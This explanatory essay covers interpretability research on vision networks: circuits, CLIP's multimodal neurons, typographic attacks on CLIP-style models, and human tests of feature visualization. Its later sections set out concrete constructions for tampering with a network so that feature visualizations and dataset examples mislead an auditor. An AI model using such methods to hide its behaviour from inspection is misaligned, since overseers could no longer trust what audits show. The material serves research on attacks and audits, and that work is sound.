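In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan objected that inspecting neurons and weights by hand, as in the Circuits articles, would not scale. He also questioned whether a stronger network would be easier to understand just because its concepts are closer to human ones. People understand one another's concepts easily, but neuroscientists still have great difficulty finding those concepts in the wiring of a brain. A larger network could likewise have clear concepts that are hard to recover from its weights.

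Rob Wiblin, interviewing Olah, raised the same concern about scale as Filan. Olah called it reasonable and said it was the main downside of circuits. One of his answers was that many circuits repeat the same patterns, which he calls motifs. Equivariance, for example, had simplified the curve circuit by a factor of 50, because one explanation covers many rotated copies. By that measure, the circuit's 50,000 parameters need about as much explanation as 1,000 unrelated ones.

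The rest of a network probably wouldn't give savings this large. Curves appear in photographs at every angle, so it makes sense for the network to learn a detector for each orientation, but dogs and cars are usually upright. In the dog-head circuit, left and right mirror each other, which at best halves the work. That circuit ends by combining separate cases in one neuron, which is also a motif, but Olah said this one doesn't help much with understanding a network.

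Part of his answer was to use more people. If neural networks come to make high-stakes decisions, he argued, it would not be crazy to have a thousand people audit them, since many people already work on internet security. At an hour per neuron, a thousand people could inspect a hundred thousand neurons in two and a half weeks. But they would still have to trace the circuits, and polysemantic neurons would remain ambiguous no matter how many people looked at them.

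He also hoped to find larger structures made up of many circuits, as tissues are made up of cells. Researchers could then use these structures to find the parts of a network that matter for safety and study only those in detail.

### Finding circuits automatically

Olah was less keen on having machines do the analysis. He liked the idea of people understanding networks themselves, and thought proposals to automate the work relied on too many immature ideas. Later researchers still automated one part of it, the search for the connections that matter for a given feature.

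*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) starts from the assumption that a small part of a trained network can compute nearly the same values for a feature as the whole network does. To find that part, the method scores how important each connection is to the feature and removes those with the lowest scores.

A typical score multiplies a weight by the gradient of the feature with respect to that weight, and ignores the sign. This estimates how much the feature would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 scores 1, while a weight of 3 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.03. The method would remove the second weight first, although it is six times as large as the first.

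*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram et al., 2024) starts from a concept instead of a neuron. Its method takes a few example images of the concept and traces how the activations in one layer depend on those in earlier layers. Rajaram and colleagues found that the resulting circuits affect the network's output and that editing them can protect large pretrained models against some adversarial attacks.

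Andrade (2025) used pruning to extract a separate circuit for each output category of an ImageNet classifier. The procedure prunes the fully connected layers first, then the convolutional ones. Removing connections can shift the output up or down overall, so the procedure also adjusts one constant to correct for this. On 30 new images per category, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the full network.

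Such circuits can be small. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* measures how well a circuit can replace the original output unit, using a score called circuit substitution accuracy. The median circuit needed only 5% of the network's connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score.

Pruning often raised the score at first. At its peak, the median circuit scored 188% of the unpruned baseline, with about 13% of the connections left. The proposed explanation is that competing pathways in the full network interfere with one another, and pruning removes some of this interference. If so, the best-scoring circuit isn't a faithful copy, because the interference is part of how the original network works. Studying only that circuit would make the network seem simpler than it is.

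The circuits for different categories shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections. When two circuits overlap heavily, explaining one could make the other much easier to explain.

After pruning, people still have to work out what the remaining connections compute, and even a small share of a network's connections can be a lot for a person to study. In a network the size of InceptionV1, 5% of the parameters would be about 340,000, nearly seven times as many as in the curve circuit.

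## What did the same tools find in CLIP, and where did they stop working?

In March 2021, members of the team that had traced circuits in InceptionV1 published a study of CLIP. They focused on the image half of RN50x4, which is much further ahead of AlexNet in training data than in parameters. Using mostly the same tools as before, they found neurons that respond to one person or idea in photographs, drawings and written words. But they had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models.

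### Matching pictures with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues built CLIP's training set by searching the internet for 500,000 words and phrases, most of them taken from English Wikipedia. They kept up to 20,000 captioned pictures for each, 400 million in total (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. In RN50x4 each list has 640 numbers. Training repeats these steps:

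1. Take a batch of 32,768 pictures with their captions and run them through the two encoders.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every picture and every caption, which gives about a billion values.
3. Multiply the similarities by a scale factor that the model learns.
4. For each picture, use a softmax to turn its similarities into probabilities over all the captions. Do the same for each caption over all the pictures.
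5. Adjust both encoders to make the true pairings more probable.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and one picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. The scale factor starts at about 14.3, which gives the right caption a probability of 77%. At the factor's upper limit of 100, the probability is more than 99.9%.

Radford and colleagues first tried to predict each caption word for word. This was slow, because people can describe the same picture in many ways. Matching whole captions to pictures was much more efficient and gave them a classifier that needed no further training. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with "A photo of a husky" and a similar sentence for every other category, and picks the closest.

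ImageNet's categories are all common nouns, while captions also contain names, verbs and adjectives. A film still, a comic panel and a photo of a toy may look different, but if their captions all mention Spider-Man, the text encoder will probably give those captions similar lists. The image encoder then has to give the pictures similar lists too.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) argue that language models usually learn abstract features for topics, so when CLIP matches captions with pictures, either its text encoder must give up those features or its image encoder must develop visual versions of them. They also found that the features of an early version of CLIP, which predicted captions word by word, seemed quite similar. If so, learning from captions matters more than the matching method.

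CLIP also learned to recognize written words, presumably because the text in a picture often helps to identify its caption. Radford and colleagues tested this by turning sentences into images and training a simple classifier on CLIP's output to judge whether each sentence was positive or negative. The classifier was right 80.5% of the time, about as often as a simple model that received the words as text. But without extra training, CLIP recognized only 88.4% of handwritten digits, compared with 92.5% for a basic classifier trained on the raw pixels.

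### Spider-Man and other multimodal neurons

In 2005 neuroscientists reported human neurons that responded to a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP. They compared one of these with a neuron that detects people in InceptionV1:

| Kind of image | CLIP RN50x4, neuron 244 | InceptionV1, neuron 483 |
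|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | people's faces |
| Drawings | Spider-Man comics, spider icons | no significant response |
| Written words | "spider" and others | no significant response |

The comparison shows what changed, but it covers only one hand-picked neuron from each network. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons.

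They focused on the last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 neurons in RN50x4. Besides optimized images and dataset examples, they turned English words into images and recorded which words activated each neuron most. They then sorted neurons into families by hand, including these:

| Family | What one of its neurons responds to |
|---|---|
| People | crosses, paintings of Jesus and his written name |
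| Emotions | smiles and words such as "joy" |
| Colours | yellow things and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Regions | the names, buildings, clothing and wildlife of one part of the world |
| Letter patterns | the ending "-ing", in different sizes and even rotated |

About 4% of the neurons respond mainly to a geographic region, or up to 8% by a looser definition. Many of these also respond to that region on an unlabelled world map. The optimized image for a South African neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers did not know. They looked it up and learned that it was the name of a South African television drama.

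Other neurons revealed prejudices in the training data. One responded to the written words "terrorism" and "attack" as well as "Islam" and "Muslim". OpenAI also reported a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. An accuracy score would not reveal such associations unless someone tested for them.

### The Trump neuron at every level of activation

Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. To see what the Trump neuron in RN50x4 responds to, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them blind, as they had for the curve detector.

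More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures and political slogans. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

Some images, including rainbow flags and pictures of Martin Luther King Jr., gave negative values before the ReLU. The sample had only four images about black and gay rights, so the team collected twenty more from an image search without checking their activations first. These reliably gave values about three to six standard deviations below zero. But the ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so later layers receive the same value from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any other image that leaves it inactive.

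Weak activations matter because they are much more common than strong ones. Suppose activations become ten times rarer with every additional ten standard deviations. Images that activate a neuron at 10 standard deviations would then be 100 times as common as those at 30. Researchers who look only at the strongest examples see only how the neuron behaves in rare cases.

A neuron's strongest activations can be a misleading guide to what it responds to. One neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other clear signs of East Africa, but in more than 400 labelled images, its medium activations seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. The label "East Africa" fits the top images but leaves out this more common response, which also matters more for bias.

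These studies show what share of the images at a given activation belong to a category, but not how many images in that category the neuron misses. The work is also slow. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to study three neurons, one each for a region, Trump and mental illness. At 500 images per neuron, the last layer of RN50x4 alone would need about 1.3 million labels.

### How many neurons have one clear meaning?

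Goh and colleagues judged 50 neurons sampled from the final convolutional layer. They called 38 of them (76%) interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, though each of their meanings could be understood, and three (6%) remained unexplained.

A sample is better evidence than a gallery of the most striking cases. But the researchers were judging their own explanations, and they made no comparable sample for AlexNet or InceptionV1. The share of InceptionV1's neurons that the team understood depends on how many it had studied. So we can't tell from these numbers whether CLIP's neurons are clearer than those in the earlier models. Later researchers took up that question by testing people on CLIP neurons.

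The researchers also tested how well the neurons' activations could predict an image's category. They trained a classifier on the activations but limited each ImageNet category to about three neurons on average. The right category was among the classifier's top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing and about 82% for AlexNet. Several categories shared a neuron for birds, for example, and others shared one for dogs. CLIP had therefore learned groupings much like ImageNet's hierarchy without being given it.

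Neurons also combine to represent things that have no neuron of their own. If we ignore where things are in the picture, the similarity between a picture and a caption is approximately

(v · W t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

where v holds the activations of the last layer's neurons, t is the text encoder's output and W is a table of learned weights. For a given caption, W t shows how much each neuron adds to the match. For "I feel jealous", the main neurons were one for success and one for grumpiness. To check such results, the researchers took the most important neuron for each emotion, raised its activation on a blank image and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. This is direct evidence that the neuron affects the match, though they had tidied the published combinations by hand.

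Some concepts didn't break down this way. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often recognize photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but found no neuron for the city. CLIP didn't seem to represent it with a simple combination of neurons for things like "California" and "city" either. A list of what every neuron responds to would therefore still leave out some of what CLIP can recognize.

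Many of CLIP's polysemantic neurons also differed from those in InceptionV1. The cat faces and car fronts that activate InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 seem to have nothing in common. In CLIP, one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The words in each group look alike, but the neurons also respond to other kinds of images connected with each meaning. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined".

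They suggest that CLIP may have confused the words early in training and kept the connection after learning to tell them apart. Or the overlap may help it fit more features into its neurons, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. They do not rule out coincidence, since with so many words and meanings, some neurons could combine two similar-looking words by chance.

### Separate pictures for separate facets

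Multimodal neurons are difficult to visualize with one optimized image. A happiness neuron, for example, has separate facets that respond to smiling faces and to the word "joy". Optimization may blend these facets into a confusing image or show only one. The 2017 diversity term encourages several images to differ from one another, but it doesn't let a researcher choose whether an image shows a face or text.

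Faceted feature visualization, which Goh developed, does allow this. A researcher first collects images on a theme, such as faces, text, logos or buildings. The next step is to train a linear probe, a single set of weights that separates these images from ordinary photographs using the activations of a lower layer. The search then maximizes

f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here x is the image, g(x) is the lower layer's activations, and f computes the chosen neuron's activation from them, so the first term is the ordinary objective. The gradient ∇f gives how fast the neuron's activation changes with each lower activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) estimates how much each lower neuron contributes, using the same linear approximation as the labels in an activation atlas. The probe's weights w reward contributions that fit the theme and penalize those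 that don't.

A simpler objective, f(g(x)) + w · g(x), would reward anything that fits the theme, whether or not it affects the neuron. Suppose the lower layer has three neurons that respond to smiles, noses and letters. The happiness neuron's activation is twice the smile activation plus twice the letter activation, so its gradient is (2, 0, 2). The probe for faces has weights (1, 1, −1).

| Image | Smile, nose and letter activations | Neuron alone | With the simpler term | With the faceted term |
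|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face without expression | 0, 12, 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Smiling face | 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| The word "joy" | 0, 0, 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The neuron's activation alone doesn't favor the smile over the word. With the simpler term, the expressionless face scores highest because of its prominent nose. The gradient is zero for noses, so the nose adds nothing to the faceted term, and the smile scores highest. Goh and colleagues found that the faceted term produced far better images in practice.

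The method made CLIP's emotion neurons much easier to read, producing faces that smiled, cried or looked shocked. But it shows only the facets that someone thinks to ask for. Because it steers the search towards a theme, a face in the image is also weaker evidence that the neuron responds to faces. For the gallery of neuron families, the researchers chose the ordinary or faceted image that best illustrated each neuron. They also looked at hundreds of other stimuli before labelling the neurons, so the labels have better support than the images alone would give.

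### Trouble with the largest CLIP models

In its announcement, OpenAI described many older techniques as "directly applicable to CLIP". But in the article, Goh and colleagues wrote that they had found it challenging to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons that remained unclear. That difficulty was one reason to be careful about claims that the tools had kept up. The published images came mostly from a mid-sized model on which the tools worked.

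All the original CLIP models trained on the same captioned pictures, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference. RN50x64, the largest version based on ResNet-50, uses about 16 times as much computation as RN50x4. It is deeper, has more neurons in each layer and takes larger images, with about 602,000 numbers per image compared with 249,000 for RN50x4. Larger inputs make it easier for the search to produce noise, so image size may be part of the problem. But comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these three changes, because they were made together.

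The features themselves may have been as clear as before. The researchers found multimodal neurons in all the CLIP models they examined. Dataset examples and images of words don't require optimization, so they can reveal such neurons even when optimized images fail. The problem was limited to the optimized images, so it doesn't show that larger models have neurons that are harder to understand.

### From neurons to typographic attacks

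If the same neuron responds to an object and to a written word, writing that word on something else might make CLIP classify that thing as the object. Goh and colleagues tested this by sticking handwritten labels on everyday things, which often changed CLIP's classification. They call this a typographic attack.

For a larger test, they wrote a word or symbol at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's top category to the target. Without added text, the classifier classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

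| Text added | Target category | How the researchers found the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | from a neuron | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | by trying category names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | from a neuron | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | from a neuron | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. The piggy bank attack was the weakest, but it best shows why studying neurons is useful. A neuron for finance responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs. Without knowing this, few people would expect dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

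These results support the claim that CLIP links words with objects, and show that researchers can predict a failure on new images by looking at neurons. They are weaker evidence that a particular neuron causes the failure. Trying category names also produced successful attacks, so researchers could find at least some of them without studying neurons. Switching off the finance neuron and repeating the piggy bank attack would test the cause more directly. Four years later, *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) still described multimodal neurons as a possible cause.

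### The same weakness in later models

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. Models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-like models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower on these photographs than on copies with the writing covered.

OpenAI's original models did much worse. The accuracy of the smallest, RN50, fell from 97.8% to 36.6%, and that of a version of the much larger ViT-L/14 fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Random guessing between the two options would give 50%, so both models chose the written word more often than the object.

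Ten models with the same ViT-B/16 design scored between 68% and 92% on the attacked pictures, depending on their training data. More data did not always raise the score. It fell from 80.1% with the large version of the DataComp dataset to 68.4% with the extra-large one, perhaps because the second model had learned to read better.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared five CLIP vision transformers in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. All five had trained on the same collection of about two billion captioned pictures, so the comparison mainly concerns the size of the network. These are their results on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 real photographs with misleading words:

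| Model, smallest to largest | Chose the object | Chose the written word | Chose the object after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 68.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 76.2% |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3% | 45.8% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0% | 32.5% | 75.7% |

Making the models larger did not reliably remove the weakness. On one test set, accuracy fell slightly with size across the four smallest models, but the largest model was the most accurate. On two of the other three test sets, the largest model was less accurate than the smallest.

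The repair works on attention heads. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch, and CLIP adds one more list, the class token, to summarize the whole picture. Attention heads pass information between these lists. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the class token after each layer to predict either the object or the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, but the word's appeared suddenly in the second half of the network, after a few heads that attend strongly to text.

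They then blocked some of these heads, one at a time, from writing to the class token, while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs below one point. This affected at most 10.1% of the heads and raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs by up to 22 points. When they made the heads attend more to the image patches, the attacks became stronger. These results are good evidence that the heads help cause the failure. The results also suggest that CLIP carries much of the information about written text separately from the rest of the picture before it combines the two in the class token.

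Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to photographs of skin lesions and lowered a CLIP-based cancer classifier's accuracy by up to 22 points. Their repair recovered up to 19 of those points. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) looks for a defence in learned features instead of attention heads. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests household robots with printed stickers.

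Many newer systems attach a language model to a CLIP-style encoder, and a larger language model can partly compensate for the encoder's weakness. The LLaVA family uses the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% by itself in Westerhoff and colleagues' test. LLaVA scored 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one, so the encoder must still pass on much information about the object. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%.

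The repair helps these systems much less than it helps CLIP. They usually use information from all the patches, including any text there, not just the class token. Liu and colleagues therefore switched off the selected heads for every patch in seven newer models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. Average accuracy on questions about attacked pictures rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points, compared with 12 to 23 points for the CLIP models on RTA-100.

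## Do the pictures help people predict a neuron's behaviour, and can they mislead?

The researchers who judged how many of CLIP's neurons are interpretable were grading their own explanations. A harder test is whether other people can use the pictures to predict how a neuron will respond to new images. Researchers in Tübingen ran two such tests on InceptionV1. Some of them later worked with Google DeepMind on a separate worry, that a clear-looking picture can misrepresent the neuron.

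### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it as little as possible. They also showed two new photographs, one from each extreme, and asked which one strongly activates the neuron, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

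Ten people familiar with convolutional networks did this for 45 neurons, spread over all nine Inception modules. Each person saw optimized images from the 2017 recipe in some trials, dataset examples in others, and no explanatory images in the rest.

| Images shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 82% |
| Dataset examples | 92% |
| None | close to 50% |

So feature visualizations carry information about a neuron, but ordinary photographs carry more. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

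In a second experiment, 10 experts did no better than 13 people with no background in the field. Participants did better with photographs than with feature visualizations in every arrangement. With a single strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and about 64% with a feature visualization. With the full set of eighteen images, they were right 91% and 72% of the time. The exact score for feature visualizations shouldn't be relied on much, because the 72% is ten points below the result for the same arrangement in the first experiment, which used a different selection of neurons and people.

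Galleries of feature visualizations tend to show the clearest cases, so Borowski and colleagues included nine neurons chosen because their visualizations were easy to interpret. People predicted the behaviour of these neurons slightly better than that of randomly chosen ones, but photographs still helped more than the visualizations did.

### Covering part of the photograph

One objection to this result is that dataset examples can lead people to confuse cause with coincidence, as with the snorkel and the blue water, and Borowski's task can't detect this. A participant who wrongly thinks the snorkel neuron detects water will still pick the right photograph.

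Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this mistake should lead to wrong answers. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering about a sixth of the picture. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the neuron more. Someone who knows that the neuron detects snorkels should choose the copy in which the snorkel is still visible, whereas believing that it detects water would be of little help.

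They recruited 323 people online and gave each of them only one kind of explanatory image:

| Images shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine feature visualizations | about 67% |
| Nine dataset examples, five dataset examples with four feature visualizations, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Optimized images helped people about as much as photographs did, though they should have helped more if they isolate what causes a neuron to activate. No kind of image raised accuracy by more than about seven percentage points over the 60% people achieved without images. Some of that 60% probably comes from common sense. Keeping the most prominent object visible gives 63% accuracy, and so does choosing the patch that covers the plainer region.

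Careless answering doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Zimmermann and colleagues discarded participants who failed attention checks, and two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher. Scores varied a great deal between neurons, though. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were near or just above chance on most.

The test is fair but coarse. A patch large enough to cover a dog's eye will often cover much of its face too, so the task is a poor measure of whether a picture helps people tell an eye detector from a face detector, which is the kind of distinction optimized images are supposed to be good at. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part that matters, and they suggest trying more complex changes to the image.

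### Extreme activations and expert users

Both experiments used photographs that activate a neuron very strongly. In Borowski's first experiment, the strongly activating test photographs came from the top 110 of 50,000, and the others from the bottom 20. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to measure the best performance people could reach, and they warn that less extreme photographs might give a different result.

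A neuron's strongest activations can be a poor guide to the rest, as they were for CLIP's East Africa neuron. A person who had seen only that neuron's top images could be very good at telling the photographs that activate it most from those that activate it least, and still be wrong about its more common behaviour. This problem affects both feature visualizations and top dataset examples, but it is easier to fix for dataset examples, because a researcher can also look at photographs that activate the neuron moderately.

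Doing the same with optimized images is harder. They typically activate a neuron about ten times as strongly as the photographs that activate it most. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization early, at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

Another complaint is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images. This is convincing for someone deciding whether to trust a classifier, but less so for a researcher tracing a circuit. The researcher wants to know which property of the image a neuron passes on to the next layer, and may learn more from a synthetic image that no photograph matches.

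Perhaps the best defence of the pictures is that serious researchers don't use them alone. The work on curve detectors, for example, used them only as a starting point. *Feature Visualization* said that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding without other tools.

The experiments count against a simple version of this defence. Experts did no better than lay people, and showing a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations helped no more than showing either kind alone. But the participants in Zimmermann's test spent only about four to nine seconds on each question. They also couldn't see the weights or test their own images, which is most of what an expert would want to do.

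Borowski's results for individual neurons are also weak evidence that each kind of image can help where the other doesn't. For one neuron in the layer mixed4d, four of ten participants were right with feature visualizations and nine of ten with photographs. For one in mixed5b, it was the other way round. Ten answers per neuron are too few to settle this, but they are a reason to look at both kinds of image.

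### Giving a neuron a false picture

The participants in these experiments saw pictures of a network that nobody had tampered with. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when someone tampers with the network to make the pictures misleading. For instance, a company might want to hide a bias in its model from a regulator who inspects neurons with feature visualization. Geirhos and colleagues say this scenario may rarely be plausible, and they mainly wanted to find out whether the deception was possible at all.

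The pictures can mislead because optimization starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph along the way. A small classifier can therefore distinguish the images that occur during optimization from natural ones, and a network can contain such a classifier and use its output to respond differently to the two.

Suppose neuron F detects feathers and neuron D detects doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues add a neuron A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a doughnut. The classifier's output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. Two further neurons, B and C, do the switching:

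B = max(0, D − k · E)

C = max(0, F + k · E − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. With k = 100, and activations of 3 for doughnuts and 8 for feathers, the circuit gives:

| Input | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 | max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8 | 8, the feather activation |
| Optimized image | 0 | max(0, 3 − 0) = 3 | max(0, 8 + 0 − 100) = 0 | 3, the doughnut activation |

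During optimization, C stays at zero, so the gradient reaches the pixels only through the doughnut neuron. The search dutifully draws a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish photographs from optimized images, using about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images taken from various stages of optimization. It classified 99.49% of unseen images correctly. They then altered InceptionV1 so that visualizing any output category produced the picture of a different category. Top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and the drop occurred because the classifier occasionally mistook a photograph for an optimized image. They could also make a neuron's visualization show the Mona Lisa by replacing the doughnut neuron with a filter whose weights contained the painting.

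An auditor might try to evade the classifier by changing how the visualizations are made. Geirhos and colleagues turned off the random shifts, rotations and resizing. This altered the pictures substantially, but the classifier recognized them just as reliably.

Their other method needs no classifier, and they demonstrated it on ResNet-50, which is deeper and has more parameters than InceptionV1. It adds an extra filter to each neuron, with a constant so negative that the filter outputs zero for photographs. Optimized images activate the filter strongly enough to overcome the constant. If photographs reach at most 10 on the extra filter and the constant is −12, a photograph adds max(0, 10 − 12) = 0 to the neuron's activation. An optimized image that reaches 100 adds 88, and the search then follows the extra filter instead of the original one. With this method, all 512 neurons in one layer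 had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy on validation photographs did not change.

Someone who reads the network's architecture could notice the added parts. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that once a trick is known, it is easy to build a detector for it or to change the visualization method so that it stops below the activations that trigger the extra filter. They expect attackers to adapt, as has happened with adversarial examples. They advise against relying on feature visualization to audit a model someone else trained.

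### Hiding the change in the weights

Later methods keep the architecture and change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) that an attacker can alter a model to change the images that appear to explain its neurons, including when those images are photographs from a dataset.

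Dataset examples are therefore not a safe alternative. But they record a neuron's actual responses to real photographs, so an attacker can change its top nine only by changing at least some of those responses. For example, a neuron that responds to dogs in thousands of pictures could be made to respond even more strongly to nine pictures of cars. Someone who saw only those nine would be misled, but someone who sampled photographs from the whole range of activations would have a good chance of noticing the dogs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their extra filter could do something similar if it switched on for the top few percent of photographs.

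*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that changes a neuron's optimized images and its dataset examples together, so checking one against the other is less useful. Some circuits extracted by pruning were highly robust when the attack targeted the circuit's output, but the paper also presents a different attack aimed at whole circuits.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) fine-tunes a network with a two-part objective. One part changes the visualization, and the other keeps the network's internal representations close to what they were. The paper criticizes the method in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* for preserving accuracy on the main task without explicitly preserving those representations.

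The criticism matters because fine-tuning can change what individual neurons respond to without changing the classifier's accuracy. If a neuron that used to respond to dogs now responds to cars, and other neurons now respond to dogs, a picture of a car is correct for that neuron. To show that a picture is false, an attacker has to change the picture without changing how the neuron responds to natural images, and matching accuracy is only indirect evidence that those responses are unchanged.

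### Comparing images inside an unaltered network

Tampering can make a feature visualization false, but that doesn't show that the pictures of an ordinary network are false. To check for tampering, an auditor needs to examine the weights or know who trained the model. If a researcher trusts the model but doubts that the picture is complete, they need more evidence about the neuron, such as photographs that produce every level of activation.

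Geirhos and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualized the units for output categories, because it is already clear what those units should respond to. They reasoned that if an optimized image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the layers before the output as a photograph of a cat does.

They picked ten categories at random and made ten optimized images for each. At every layer, they computed the rank correlation between two images' activations, then rescaled it so that pairs of photographs score 0 on average if they come from different categories and 1 if they come from the same category. Suppose a layer's average correlation is 0.3 for photographs from different categories, 0.5 for photographs from the same category, and 0.32 for a photograph and an optimized image of the same category.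 The optimized images' rescaled score is then (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for an optimized cat resembled those for a photographed cat about as much as the activations for a photographed aeroplane did. The scores rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that feature visualization fails to explain how networks process natural images. The experiment covers output categories, but researchers mostly want to understand neurons in the middle of the network. Its correlation also compares activations position by position, which favours photographs of the same category because they tend to share a background and have the object near the centre. An optimized image is meant to leave out the background, so it would lose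 some similarity even if it showed exactly what the unit detects.

One possible explanation for the large gap is that any unfamiliar image would score badly. Geirhos and colleagues checked this by measuring the similarity between photographs of the same category in two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, these photographs were still much more similar to each other than an optimized image was to an ImageNet photograph of the same category. Ordinary differences between collections of photographs therefore don't fully explain the gap.

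Passing the check wouldn't prove much either. A neuron might detect grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows standing on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, and most people would conclude that the neuron detects cows. Dataset examples pass almost automatically because they are photographs, so the check can't show that they are the more truthful explanation.

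### What a maximum can and can't tell you

Part of the problem is that feature visualization looks for the image that activates a neuron most, and we can infer little about the rest of a function from its highest point. Geirhos and colleagues proved a formal version of this.

They treat a neuron as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and gives an activation between 0 and 1. A viewer receives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values. The viewer then has to predict f for every other image. One safe strategy is always to guess the midpoint between the two values. The error can then never exceed half the distance between them:

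|f(x) − guess| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem states that no strategy can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any f and any way of turning the pictures into predictions, there is another function with the same two images and the same two values for which the prediction is wrong by at least that much on some image. This holds even if the viewer knows that f is a neural network and that it is the best possible fit to some set of training data.

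An image with a single pixel is enough to show why:

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of neuron 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

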